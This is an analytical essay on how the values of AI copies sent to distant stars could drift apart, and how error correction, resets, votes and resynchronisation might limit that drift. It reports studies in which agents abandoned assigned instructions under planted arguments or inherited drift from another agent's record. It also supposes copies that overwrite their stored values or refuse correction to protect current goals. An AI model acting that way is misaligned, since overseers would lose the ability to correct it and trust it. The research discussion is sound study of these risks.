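A copy also has to keep the text intact between one launch and the next. Suppose each stored bit has a 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of flipping each day, which is plausible for ordinary computer memory. After a billion years, a single unprotected version would be random noise. With three versions, repaired by a daily majority vote, about 250 of the 10¹² bits would be wrong. With five, the chance of even one wrong bit would be about one in 80 million. Without the daily repair, all five versions would also become random noise.

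Storing five versions at each of five sites would take 25 times the space. That would be a heavy burden if a copy protected all its data this way, but not if it protected only its values.

### What error correction leaves untouched

The weakest point of these calculations is the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose some fault corrupts the same bit in all three versions once in every 10²⁰ bits. Such a fault would be 100,000 times rarer than an ordinary copying error, but more than a billion times as common as a failed vote. Over 100 billion replications it would alter about a thousand copies, and adding more versions would not help.

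Forethought accepts that errors are not independent when a meteor hits a computer. It proposes keeping versions in many places and replacing any that are lost, since such events are rare and usually easy to notice. This works for meteors and earthquakes, but less well for a mistake in the design of the copying machinery, which every copy would inherit and which might leave no visible damage. An origin could reduce this risk by using several unrelated designs, but it would then have to make sure they all read the values the same way.

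The checking hardware can fail too. Von Neumann's method allows for this by repeating the vote on several machines, but it needs parts that are fairly reliable to begin with. If each version has a bit wrong 40 per cent of the time, a vote among three is still wrong about 35 per cent of the time. Kowald's problem returns here because each probe makes its own chips. If their quality fell far enough, a perfectly stored program would start to run incorrectly. Kowald assumes that a probe passes on all its defects. Error correction therefore removes that assumption only where the probe can compare its work with something exact. It can do that for digital data, but for physical parts only as far as calibration allows.

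Redundancy protects less well against deliberate tampering. Forethought concludes that, with enough redundancy, only a global catastrophe or intelligent action could destroy the stored information. At a remote star, the copy itself is best placed to take such action, because it controls every version of the text and the machine that compares them. A copy that still has the origin's values has good reason to preserve them, but one whose values have already changed could overwrite all the versions at once, and every later vote would then confirm the new text.

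Wiley finds it reassuring that many people never develop a malignant tumour, even though a person's cells divide about 100,000 times as often in a lifetime as probes would need to replicate to cover the Galaxy. But his comparison concerns runaway reproduction, and a slight change in values would be much harder to spot.

The most important limit of error correction is that it can preserve a stored text without preserving how the agent interprets it. It ensures that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly but, as Forethought points out, does not prevent changes that come from processing data correctly. An AI has to learn about its surroundings, and learning may change its values if they are not fully separated from the rest of its thinking. Its concepts may also shift, so that the same words come to mean something else. And perfect copying preserves any ambiguity in the original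 goal, such as the two readings of "half".

Storing the original mind narrows this gap, because a copy could start it up and ask it. Forethought proposes this along with other safeguards, such as supervision and regular resets. But the restored mind would know nothing about what had happened since launch. If the question concerned organisms under the ice of a comet, someone would first have to tell it about them, probably the copy that had spent centuries studying them.

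## How fast values move when copies learn separately

If learning changes a copy's values, the time until the copy becomes misaligned depends on both the speed and the pattern of the change. Its values might wander at random, move steadily in one direction, or wander while something keeps pulling them back. The example rates for these patterns are only illustrative.

### Random wandering

Suppose that each century a copy's experiences push its figure of 50 per cent up or down by about one point, and that each push is independent of the others. Pushes in opposite directions partly cancel, so the copy's distance from 50 grows more slowly than the number of pushes. If D is the sum of the pushes x₁, x₂ and so on, then D² contains the square of each push and also products such as 2x₁x₂. The products are negative as often as positive, so they average to zero and only the squares remain. This gives

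average of D² = σ²t

where σ² is the drift rate and t is the time. The typical distance reaches the tolerance δ when σ²t = δ², so the divergence time is

T = δ²/σ²

With a drift rate of 1 squared point per century and a tolerance of 10 points, T is 100 centuries, or 10,000 years. By then, about a third of the copies would be outside the origin's tolerance, and about another third would have left it at some point and returned.

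If two siblings launched together wander independently, the average squared distance between them grows as 2σ²t. They typically become misaligned with each other after 5,000 years, half the time either takes to become misaligned with the origin. If instead shared influences caused nine tenths of the variance in their movement, they would take 50,000 years to separate by 10 points, although each would still become misaligned with the origin after about 10,000.

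If 25 figures wandered independently at this rate and the origin cared about the overall distance, the squared distance would grow 25 times as fast, so T would be 400 years.

### Steady movement

Learning might also push a copy's values mostly one way. For example, a copy might get a little more used to mining with every comet it takes apart. If its figure rises at a constant rate r, its distance from the origin is rt, and it reaches the tolerance at

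T = δ/r

At a tenth of a point per century, a copy's values take 10,000 years to move 10 points. Siblings that move in the same direction at the same speed never disagree with each other, even after both have moved further than the origin tolerates. If they move in opposite directions, they are 10 points apart after 5,000 years.

If the origin doubles its tolerance to 20 points, the steady copy takes 2δ/r, or 20,000 years, to reach the limit, because it covers the second ten points as quickly as the first. The wandering copy takes (2δ)²/σ² = 4δ²/σ², or 40,000 years. Many of its pushes undo earlier ones, so it needs four times as many to get twice as far.

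A copy's values could easily move both randomly and steadily, in which case the average squared distance is σ²t + r²t². With the rates used here, random pushes contribute 1 squared point in the first century and steady movement contributes 0.01. The contributions are equal after 10,000 years, and after 40,000 the steady movement accounts for four fifths of the total. Someone who watched the copy for a century would see almost only random movement, and could miss the steady movement that later contributes most of the distance.

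### Wandering with a pull back

Suppose something keeps removing part of the difference, such as a regular comparison with the stored original. If it removes a fraction κ of the deviation per century, the squared deviation shrinks by about 2κ per century while random pushes add σ². These balance when the average squared deviation, or variance, is

σ²/2κ

If κ is 5 per cent per century, the variance settles at 10 squared points and the copy is typically about 3 points from the origin, however long it lasts. It is outside the tolerance about 0.2 per cent of the time. Two siblings are typically 4.5 points apart.

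The pull also greatly delays the first time the copy leaves the tolerance:

| Pattern of movement | Average time to reach 10 points | Average time to reach 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| Random, σ² = 1 per century | 10,000 years | 40,000 years |
| Steady, r = 0.1 per century | 10,000 years | 20,000 years |
| Random, with a pull of 5% per century | 130,000 years | 200 billion years |

The last figure is many times the age of the universe, and we shouldn't take it as a forecast. It depends on every push being small, but a single persuasive argument might move a copy by 20 points in a day. It also depends on the pull being towards the origin's values. If conditions at one star keep drawing a copy towards 35, and conditions at another keep drawing its sibling towards 65, the pull keeps their values apart.

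A weak pull is hard to detect early on. After 100 years, the average squared distance is 0.95 with the pull and 1 without it, but after 10,000 years it is 10 with the pull and 100 without it.

### What human history suggests

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that human values have drifted through history much like a random walk, with no obvious limit to how far they can go. He argues that if we care much less about other people's values the further they are from our own, we should expect the values of the distant future to be very wrong. Some of the drift happens within individuals, and some happens as whole cultures change together. Values also change when power passes from one group to another, even if nobody changes their mind.

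Hanson expects many of these processes to speed up as society does. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he applies this to AIs and to emulations, which are human brains run as software, and suggests that their economy might double every few months. If they inherit our mix of reluctance to change and admiration for cultural activists, he sees no reason for their natural rate of internal drift, relative to this faster pace, to be very different from ours.

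Suppose values drift by 1 squared point per century in an economy that doubles every twenty years. If the drift rate is proportional to the growth rate, values would drift 80 times as fast in an economy that doubles every three months. The divergence time would fall from 10,000 years to 125, only slightly longer than one trip between stars in the running example.

But an origin doesn't have to give its copies the human admiration for rebels. Hanson accepts that an AI might drift less internally if it kept its values in a small, well-protected part of its program. Forethought lists hunger, ageing and social pressure among the reasons human values change. A designer could remove or reduce these, though copies would still meet new information and arguments. The historical record is also too short to show whether human values drift freely or a weak pull limits how far they move.

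### Resets and votes

Forethought suggests several ways for an institution run by AIs to prevent drift even if individual AIs sometimes change their goals. One is to consult a fresh version of the stored original mind on new or important questions. The answer could depend on which facts that version hears and in what order, so Forethought proposes starting many versions, briefing each differently, and letting them discuss the answer and advise on how to brief further versions.

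The procedure can also reveal drift. If the versions reach different conclusions because they heard the arguments in a different order, and they agree that the order shouldn't matter, something has gone wrong. It is also a warning sign if a less informed version hears an honest summary of what an experienced one wants to do and is confident that doing it would break a rule the original never wanted broken.

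Doing this for every decision would be impractical. For routine work, Forethought suggests frequently resetting each AI to a state that the institution has tested thoroughly. Where a task needs long experience, less experienced AIs can supervise and block any catastrophic action, even if they cannot judge every step. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) takes a similar approach with current language models. It leaves the working models unchanged and trains a separate agent to steer them back when they drift from their goal.

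Resets limit both random and steady movement. With the rates used above, a copy that resets every 1,000 years reaches a typical random deviation of about 3 points and a steady one of 1 point before the reset returns both to zero. The reset also erases what the copy has learned. The copy could leave notes for its next self, but the notes might carry some of the drift.

Votes are more limited, and Forethought recommends them for drift that is effectively random. Suppose a probe runs 25 copies that drift independently and adopts the middle value of their answers. That value would take about 16 times as long to drift 10 points as a single copy's would. But if all 25 also rose steadily by a tenth of a point per century, their middle value would still rise 10 points, to near 60, after 10,000 years.

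Forethought concludes that, more likely than not, an institution could eliminate nearly all the internal drift it wanted to. It also warns that the same measures would block changes that come from reflection, which many agents would welcome. Repeatedly resetting the AIs might also harm them, if their interests matter morally.

### An argument that persuades every copy

Votes among copies have the same weakness as votes among stored versions of a text, because copies of one program may share a flaw. Suppose each of 25 copies has a 10 per cent chance of accepting some bad argument. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that a majority accepts it is about one in six million. If the argument exploits a flaw they all have, the chance is still 10 per cent. Starting a fresh version of the original doesn't help either, because it has the same flaw.

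Forethought proposes avoiding troublesome arguments. The institution could build weak AIs that recognise dangerous arguments and keep them away from the others, or stop investigating unnecessary philosophical ideas. This should work if an argument divides the copies, because their disagreement serves as a warning, but there is no such warning if it persuades every copy equally. A less informed version of the agent might still object to a summary of the conclusion, unless the summary persuades it too.

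Some AI agents share a weakness of this kind. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents an instruction that favoured one value over another, followed by twelve programming tasks in random order. In one test, the instruction told the agents to save time by reusing a stored login check, while comments planted in the code argued for security. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini obeyed the instruction at first, but by the ninth task all ten runs were violating it, so a vote among them would have supported the violation.

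GPT-5 mini also gave up instructions that conflicted with security or privacy much more readily than instructions that supported them, probably because of its training. Two other models, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, rarely broke the rule about login checks, so a panel of different models might have caught the problem. The test doesn't show that GPT-5 mini's underlying values changed. It may have valued security all along and become less likely to follow an instruction that conflicted with security.

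### Goal drift in present-day agents

Newer models generally keep to an assigned goal much better than older ones, but many of them can pick up drift from another agent. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit. News items and emails from stakeholders urged them to cut carbon emissions instead, and no investment served both aims. The drift score ranged from 0, when all the money was in stocks that suited the assigned goal, to 1, when all of it was in the others.

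Over 30 trading quarters, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, while all the newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed no drift apart from minor fluctuations. Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after 30 quarters of drift, with access to its full record. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued its drift for the next ten quarters. Claude and Gemini versions that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

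These models had not drifted on their own, but several did after reading another agent's record. A copy that resets itself might therefore still drift because of the notes it reads afterward. The effect depended on the task, and in a simulated emergency room where agents had to put insured patients first, only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift after taking over.

The trading simulation comes from *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), which tested four earlier models with 20 random variations of each set-up. It measured drift as the drop in the share of its budget an agent put into the right stocks, compared with a run without pressure, so a fall from 80 to 60 per cent counts as 0.2. The models drifted by 0.51 to 0.93 when given a plain instruction to maximise profit, and by 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to minimise emissions. Telling them more forcefully to ignore the competing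 aim significantly reduced the drift.

Arike and colleagues also told agents to pursue profit for a while as a means of reducing emissions later. GPT-4o mini had trouble switching back after 16 quarters. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, even when the profit phase had lasted 64 quarters, but it sometimes failed to sell a few old ones. Across the models, agents usually drifted more by failing to sell old stocks than by buying the wrong ones. Copies might likewise keep an old mine running long after they had stopped opening new ones.

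To find out why agents drifted, the team replaced the profit phase with a long stretch of filler, which caused little drift. When they instead replaced the agent's own earlier replies with meaningless sentences, drift rose with the number of sentences. This suggests that agents drift mainly because they imitate the pattern of behaviour in their record, and less because they are far from the original instruction. But most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

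### Evidence of a restoring pull

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, fitted an equation like the one for wandering with a pull. Three open models took part in conversations of about eight to ten turns, including a rewriting task in which users gradually made requests that conflicted with the original instructions. At each turn, Dongre and colleagues measured how far the model's word probabilities were from those of GPT-4.1, which they used as the reference. They then fitted

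change in D = a + bD + noise

where D is the distance and a negative b means that large deviations tend to shrink. The distance settles where the average change is zero, at −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so the distance settled at about 20. Reminders of the goal lowered this to about 18, and in a separate customer service task they reduced the average distance by 6 to 12 per cent.

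This is weaker evidence for a pull than it looks. If each turn's distance were an independent random number around a fixed average, a lower value would tend to follow an unusually high one, and the fitted b would be about −1. The values for GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 70B without reminders were −0.96 and −1.05, so noise alone would explain them equally well. Taken literally, the value of −2.44 for Llama 3.1 8B with reminders would mean that deviations grow with every turn. In the rewriting task, reminders also slightly raised the level at which the 70B model settled. The results do suggest that drift didn't keep growing within these short conversations, which is encouraging, but the distance measures a model's choice of words, which is only weak evidence about its values.

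### How identical agents come apart

Identical agents can come to behave very differently within hours. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, placed 13 agents running Claude Opus 4.7 on separate but identical simulated islands for 30 hours and gave them no task. Every hour the island reset and the agent lost its working memory but kept its notes. Eight agents recorded a way to climb the highest peak. Another never stepped onto a raised platform and spent most of its time arranging blocks into pictures, including a clock, a butterfly and a sailboat.

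All 13 agents ran the same underlying model, so their lasting differences were in their notes and the programs they had written. Those notes affected their later performance. Agents with experience generally did better on new tasks than agents without it, and removing a false belief from the notes also helped. Cloos and colleagues didn't measure values, and most of the differences could be in habits and beliefs. If the 13 agents pooled their notes, some of the differences might disappear.

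Copies can begin to diverge even without different experiences. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two runs of the model Qwen3-32B on the same programming task, at a setting meant to make it always choose the most likely next word. The runs matched for the first 93 tokens (words or parts of words) and then diverged, and only one solved the task. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) found that biased memories changed how agents used their tools in every model it tested, even when only a small fraction of the retrieved memories were biased. A copy's history can therefore influence its decisions without changing its program.

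### How identical agents influence each other

Groups of identical models that keep in touch can settle on something different from what each would choose alone. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), found that a group can develop a collective bias even when its members show none in isolation. The bias arises as the agents interact and build up different memories.

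Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied how this depends on group size. In each round, two randomly chosen agents picked one of two words, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds. To simulate very large groups, the researchers calculated each model's probability of choosing each word for every possible memory, then drew choices from those probabilities without running the model.

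Interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that individual agents already had, or create one where there had been none. For example, individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". According to Quadir's August 2026 announcement of the study for City St George's, University of London, the groups ranged from two agents to a million. Larger groups were more predictable, and above a certain size a group that reached agreement always chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

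With one pair of words, the smallest groups of GPT-4o agents that Flint and colleagues plotted chose the more popular word 62.6 per cent of the time, so two isolated groups of that size would disagree about 47 per cent of the time. Groups of one larger size chose it 98.1 per cent of the time, so two of them would disagree about 4 per cent of the time. The largest groups always agreed. Large colonies of identical copies might therefore independently adopt the same convention, even one that their members would not have chosen alone. They would then agree with each other but differ from the origin. However, choosing a word to match a partner is very different from choosing an ultimate aim, and Quadir reports that the researchers do not present the bias as a departure from human values.

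Copies might also pass on preferences through messages that never mention them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported such an effect between models that shared a starting point, and called it subliminal learning. They told one model to love cats and had it continue sequences of random-looking numbers. When they trained a second model on the numbers alone, it sometimes favoured cats too. If changes in values could spread between copies this way, a copy that checked its neighbours' messages for suspicious content might find nothing wrong.

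Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, think the effect is fragile. In the open models they tested, it depended on LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the model, and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended heavily on context. In one test, a model trained this way mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers about its favourite animal, compared with 9 per cent before training. When Nief and colleagues left out the introductory text from its training, the figure fell to 13 per cent. They couldn't check the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its training method. The effect may therefore be real, but it is probably too unstable for anyone to predict how much one copy would influence another.

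### Why there is still no drift rate

None of these results gives a value for σ² or r that would apply to an origin's copies. In the trading and coding tests, the agents received their goals as written instructions, and Arike and colleagues say they did not study goals acquired in training. Only the record in front of the models changed as they worked, so a fresh start without that record would remove the drift. But a copy that learned for centuries might alter the program itself.

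The tests are also short. Thirty hours on the island is about a 300,000th of a thousand years, and a perfect record over a short test is weak evidence about rare failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no wrong purchases in 240 runs, which would be unsurprising even if it had a 1 per cent chance of failure in each run. An agent with that failure rate would almost certainly fail at least once in a thousand runs.

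The scores also don't measure distance in values. A score of 0.5 in the trading test shows how an agent divided its money under pressure that the researchers designed. To convert it into a drift rate, we would have to know how often a copy would face similar pressure, and whether its response reflected a change in its aims.

It is also unclear whether greater capability would slow drift or speed it up. The improvement from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.1 suggests later systems may resist pressure better, and a more capable copy might notice changes in itself sooner. But it would also think of more arguments, including some that no earlier version had faced.

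A better experiment would let many copies of an AI learn separately for a long time, with the learning permanently changing their programs. At intervals, researchers would give all the copies the same information, ask about their aims, and compare their answers with those of an unchanged original. If the average squared distance from the original grew in proportion to time, the copies would be wandering at random. If it grew with the square of time, they would be moving steadily, and if it levelled off, something would be pulling them back. The experiment might detect fast drift within a few years. It would almost certainly miss a steady movement of a tenth of a point per century, which could still take a copy out of the origin's tolerance in 10,000 years.

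## Delay, resynchronisation and permanent loss of contact

Separated copies that can compare their values often enough can correct each other before they drift far. How often they can do this depends on the distance between them and how fast they think. Over billions of years, it also depends on the expansion of the universe, which will eventually cut most of the distant colonies off from home.

### What a message can achieve

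The *round-trip delay* is the time a signal takes to reach a copy and return. For a copy at distance L, it is 2L/c, where c is the speed of light. The table assumes that the origin is near the Sun. The last column shows how long the delay would seem to a mind that thought a million times faster than a human.

| Where the copy is | Distance | Round-trip delay | Delay at a million times human speed |
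|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite side of an Earth-sized planet | 20,000 km | 0.13 seconds | 1.5 days |
| Nearest star | 4.25 light years | 8.5 years | 8.5 million years |
| Far edge of the Milky Way | 75,000 light years | 150,000 years | 150 billion years |
| Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy | 2.5 million light years | 5 million years | 5 trillion years |

On a single planet, the origin can supervise its copies, because a copy that asks before every decision loses only a fraction of a second each time. At the nearest star, a copy can still ask about anything that can wait eight and a half years, such as whether to take a moon apart, but it has to deal with a failing reactor by itself. A copy at the far edge of the Galaxy will have had 150,000 years of new experiences before it gets an answer, and may no longer care what the origin thinks.

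The origin can broadcast its current values continuously instead of waiting for copies to ask, and the broadcast reaches each copy after half the round-trip delay. But the origin must wait the full round trip to find out whether a copy has accepted a correction.

*Resynchronisation* is a periodic exchange in which separated copies compare their values and remove the differences. Suppose the origin and a copy ten light years away agree before launch to send each other their figures at the start of every century and to move to the average. The origin sends 47 and the copy sends 55. Ten years later each has received the other's figure and can calculate the average, 51, without a further reply. During those ten years the origin has moved up by 0.3 and the copy down by 0.2. If they add these changes to the average, the origin ends at 51.3 and the copy at 50.8, so the difference between them has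 shrunk from 8 points to half a point.

The remaining difference is whatever arose while the messages were travelling. At the drift rate used earlier, 1 squared point per century, it is typically about 0.45 points for copies ten light years apart and 39 points for copies 75,000 light years apart, which is far outside a tolerance of 10. The procedure also requires both copies to accept the average. A copy that protects its present goals would refuse, unless keeping the agreement is one of those goals.

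### Delay for a fast mind

A mind that thinks k times faster than a human experiences every delay as k times longer. At a million times human speed, a year of thought takes about thirty seconds, and light covers only 300 metres in what feels like a second. If two such minds were on opposite sides of a planet, each would wait what feels like a day and a half for the other's answer.

Divergence depends on how long news takes to travel compared with how quickly new ideas arise. When a message took months to cross a continent, people changed their customs and speech faster than the changes could spread, and dialects became separate languages. Faster communication has since tended to reduce such differences. Very fast minds could again change faster than news spreads, even on one planet. If a copy's values drift by a certain amount per year of its own thinking, copies that would take 10,000 years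 to diverge at human speed would take less than four days at a million times that speed. In that time a signal covers about a four-hundredth of the distance to the nearest star.

A copy's values might not drift faster just because it thinks faster. Faster thinking speeds up changes that come from considering arguments, but not changes that come from watching external events, such as comets breaking up, because those events happen no sooner.

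Delay also limits the size of a single mind. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) measures this limit by the number of basic processing steps that pass while a signal crosses the system. If each step takes a millisecond, the number is about 1 for a human brain and about 3 for the internet. A humanlike mind running at normal speed could extend up to 30,000 kilometres before delays began to slow it down.

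*Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, an essay on planet-sized computers, calculates how large a mind can be if every part must receive a signal from every other part within one step of length t. The radius can be at most tc/2, where c is the speed of light, or tc/4 if the parts must also reply. With steps of a nanosecond, the mind can be only centimetres across. A mind with a radius of 6,000 kilometres, about that of the Earth, can take 25 steps a second without replies. By the same formula, a mind that included the origin and all its copies within ten light years would need 40 years for each step, including replies.

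Such a mind might still work if it were organised as a hierarchy. In the essay on planet-sized computers, Sandberg suggests that each subsystem could stay synchronised internally and exchange messages with the others on a slower timescale. He compares this to the human brain, where fast, low-level systems handle most perception and movement, and slower ones regulate them.

The comparison with a brain is less encouraging for an origin that wants loyal copies. The part of a brain that moves a hand has no time to develop goals of its own between two conscious thoughts, but a copy that thinks a million times faster than a human would experience 40 million years between two steps of the shared mind. The top layer could direct the copy only if the copy's values stayed almost unchanged for all that time.

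### Where contact ends for good

Delay slows contact within a galaxy but never ends it. The same is true within the Local Group, the 55 gravitationally bound galaxies that include the Milky Way and Andromeda. Contact within the group should become faster when these two galaxies, its largest, merge. A copy in Andromeda would now wait five million years for a reply from the Milky Way, but after the merger the delay would be more like that within a single galaxy.

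Beyond the Local Group, the accelerating expansion of space carries galaxies apart. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that a signal leaving Earth today could eventually reach galaxies now up to 16.5 billion light years away. This sphere contains about 20 billion galaxies, and its radius shrinks by about a light year every year. A traveller moving at the speed of light could go only half as far and still return. In about 150 billion years, even the nearest galaxies outside the Local Group will be out of reach. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, cite somewhat earlier dates, about 100 billion years for the Local Group and 120 billion for typical clusters.

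In *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, Olson (2022) calculates how much of an expanding civilisation can stay in touch with its home galaxy. He measures distances in *comoving* coordinates, which leave out the expansion of space, so the distance between two galaxies stays roughly fixed. In these coordinates, light that leaves now can travel at most 16.6 billion light years, even with unlimited time. For each journey or message, Olson subtracts from this limit the distance light could have covered in the same time.

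Suppose probes travel at a speed v, written as a fraction of the speed of light, to a galaxy at distance R. The journey uses R/v of the budget. Each message between the new colony and home then uses R. If exactly n messages can follow one another before the budget runs out,

R/v + nR = 16.6 billion light years

so R = 16.6v/(1 + vn) billion light years. The whole expansion eventually reaches a distance of 16.6v billion light years. Dividing the first distance by the second and cubing the result gives the share of the final volume in which at least n messages are possible:

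1/(1 + vn)³

A colony needs n to be at least 1 to report home and at least 2 to receive a reply. The formula gives these shares of the final volume:

| Expansion speed | Can never signal home | Can signal home but gets no reply | Can get at least one reply | Can complete ten round trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 25% | 17% | 58% | 3.7% |
| 0.26c | 50% | 22% | 28% | 0.4% |
| 0.5c | 70% | 17% | 13% | 0.08% |
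| Close to c | 87.5% | 8.8% | 3.7% | 0.01% |

If a probe travelling at close to the speed of light goes more than half the maximum distance, a message sent back can cover less than half that distance, so it never reaches home. Half the radius encloses an eighth of the volume, so settlements in the other seven eighths can never get a message home. Olson compares settling these galaxies, from the point of view of home, to settling the inside of a black hole.

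An origin keeps more colonies in contact by expanding quickly than by expanding slowly, although the table might suggest the opposite. The volume that can get a reply is 64 times larger at close to the speed of light than at a tenth of it. The final volume is a thousand times larger, however, so most of the additional colonies can never report home.

Communication can also remain possible in only one direction. A near-light-speed probe to a galaxy 12 billion light years away could never report its arrival, but by Olson's budget, signals sent from the origin within four billion years of the launch would still reach the colony. The origin could keep sending corrections to the copies there, but it would never learn whether those corrections had any effect.

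Olson's calculation assumes a constant expansion speed and no other civilisations in the way. It also relies on the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. Ord warns that some evidence casts doubt on that model, and that without acceleration these limits might not apply.

Olson finds that the Milky Way could exchange at most about 2,770 successive messages, or nearly 1,400 round trips, with NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group, some 6 million light years away. The number falls to about 1,510 at 11 million light years and about 70 at 230 million, the distance of the Perseus–Pisces supercluster.

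But even the first round trip to NGC 300 takes 12 million years, 1,200 times the 10,000-year divergence time in the earlier example. At that rate, the copies' values would diverge long before the expansion of space ended contact between them. The loss of contact would matter more than drift only if copies kept their values for many millions of years, perhaps because learning could not alter those values.

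How much permanent loss of contact matters to an origin depends on what it values. Sandberg and colleagues note that an origin which values knowledge shared by a whole civilisation gains little from colonies it cannot contact, while one that values happiness or beauty wherever they occur still gains from them. Olson considers an AI that cares only about its home planet and wants distant resources to protect that planet. It would have no reason to settle galaxies that can never send anything back, so it would stop expanding, provided that its copies still shared its aim. If the copies in each galaxy had their own reasons to settle the next, the expansion would continue even as values changed.

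Contact can also do harm. Ord expects that while galaxies can still reach each other, war or a dangerous ideology in one place could spread to the rest. An argument that persuades every copy that hears it would be especially dangerous in a civilisation whose members talk often, since isolation would otherwise contain it.

### Coordination without contact

Copies might be able to coordinate without exchanging messages, because a calculation gives the same result wherever and whenever it is run. Before launch, the origin could give a copy simulations of the origin's decision makers, much like the stored original mind that Forethought proposes, and keep simulations of the copy's decision makers. The two sides would also agree on how much weight to give the simulated advice. Each could then consult its simulations of the other instead of waiting for a reply.

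This could let a scattered lineage act as one agent. For example, its colonies might all keep to a ban on creating minds in order to make them suffer, even though no central authority could enforce the ban across light years. The lineage would also be better placed to resist threats from outsiders. If one colony gives in to a threat, an adversary has reason to threaten the others, but each refusal is evidence that the rest will refuse too.

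The simulations become less reliable as the real decision makers change. After 10,000 years at the drift rate used above, the origin has typically moved 10 points from its original values. A copy that has followed its simulation perfectly is then about 10 points from the real origin, compared with 14 for a copy that has drifted independently. Two copies that follow the same simulation still agree exactly, but the origin may no longer hold the values they share.

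Repetition and backups can deal with smaller problems. A copy can run an important decision many times to average out random faults in a simulation, and a stored backup or a trained successor can replace a decision maker who dies or loses power.

To prevent drift, the lineage could freeze the decision makers' values and methods of deciding, or write them into a constitution that nobody can change. The simulations would then stay accurate at any distance. But if ordinary citizens went on changing, they would eventually live under rulers whose values seemed archaic or even monstrous to them. To avoid this, the lineage might have to freeze everyone's values. It would then lose the kind of moral and political change that humans have had for most of their history, and might cope badly with unforeseen situations.

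The lineage could instead resynchronise. At each exchange, the two sides would make new simulations, investigate any surprising differences and amend the constitution if necessary. A colony at the nearest star might do this about once a century. This allows values to develop, but only if the colonies stay close enough for the exchanges to keep up with drift. The lineage therefore seems to have to either freeze its values or limit how far it spreads.

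Either choice also gives up some of the safety of living at many stars. Distance protects the other colonies from a disaster at one of them, but if they all decide alike, a mistake that destroys one could destroy the rest.

The lineage could also combine the two by reflecting for a very long time before writing a constitution, then freezing only that and letting values drift within its limits. Colonies in one galaxy or cluster could resynchronise with each other while the values of different clusters diverged. This would allow more variety than complete freezing, but it would work only if the colonies kept interpreting the constitution the same way. They might not, as in the example of the two meanings of "half".

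### Whether there are other options

Copies can stay in agreement without freezing their values or staying close together. Barring coincidence, two isolated copies can keep agreeing only if their values don't depend on anything that only one of them knows or experiences. Freezing values meets this condition, and so does a process of change that runs identically everywhere. Each copy could carry a sealed program that reflects on the origin's values, receives no local information and outputs its conclusions on fixed dates. If the program at home moved from 50 to 30 after ten thousand years, every other program would do the same, without any message.

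The lineage would still have to freeze the program and the rule that everyone obeys it, but the values could change. The origin could also accept the program's conclusions, so that its values would not change while its copies kept the old ones. The drawback is that the program could never use local discoveries, such as organisms under the ice of a comet, because a copy that entered them into its program might get a different conclusion from the others.

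Copies could also think more slowly. Sandberg (1999) notes that a widely spread mind would have to do this to stay synchronised, and Sandberg and colleagues suggest that an advanced civilisation could adjust its mental speed or hibernate. At a thousandth of human speed, a delay of 150,000 years would feel like 150 years. If drift depends on time spent thinking, copies 75,000 light years apart would then differ by about 1.2 points after an exchange, instead of 39. Simple machines could do the mining while the copies slept.

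How much the copies lose by slowing down depends on what they value. Sandberg and colleagues consider a civilisation the size of a supercluster, which a message takes 326 million years to cross. If its parts can pursue their aims separately, for example by producing happiness locally, they don't need to wait for each other, but if each step of its thinking depends on results from everywhere, the whole civilisation has to run very slowly. Slow copies would also be vulnerable to any copy that kept thinking at full speed, since it could seize a neighbouring system in what would seem like a moment to them.

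Copies could also stay in agreement by waiting before they act on new values. Suppose a copy at the far edge of the Galaxy decides that 30 per cent is right. It announces this but keeps using 50 per cent for 100,000 years, until every other copy has heard the announcement. On an agreed date, they all apply the same rule to all the announcements they have received and change together. Values could then develop at the usual speed across the Galaxy, though actions would always lag 100,000 years behind the copies' latest thinking.

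This rule would be hard to sustain, because a copy would spend 100,000 years acting on values it no longer held. The copy would have to care more about agreement than about being right, or each star would need a local guardian to enforce the rule.

Neighbours could also resynchronise only with each other, without waiting for home. This would keep every pair of adjacent systems in agreement and put no fixed limit on the expansion, but small differences between neighbours could add up to a large one across the whole chain.

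Waiting and resynchronising both require messages between colonies, so neither would work once the expansion of space had cut off contact between them. Slowing the copies' thinking would not help either, because contact would still end on the same date. After that, the colonies could stay in agreement only through frozen values, sealed programs or a tendency to reach the same conclusions independently.

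## How the drift rate bounds the size of a region

To correct a distant copy, the origin must first learn how the copy has changed. The copy keeps drifting while its report travels to the origin and the correction travels back, a round trip of 2L/c. Beyond a certain distance, the correction arrives too late to keep the copy aligned. No published work derives this limit, so the relation and the figures that follow from it are only illustrative.

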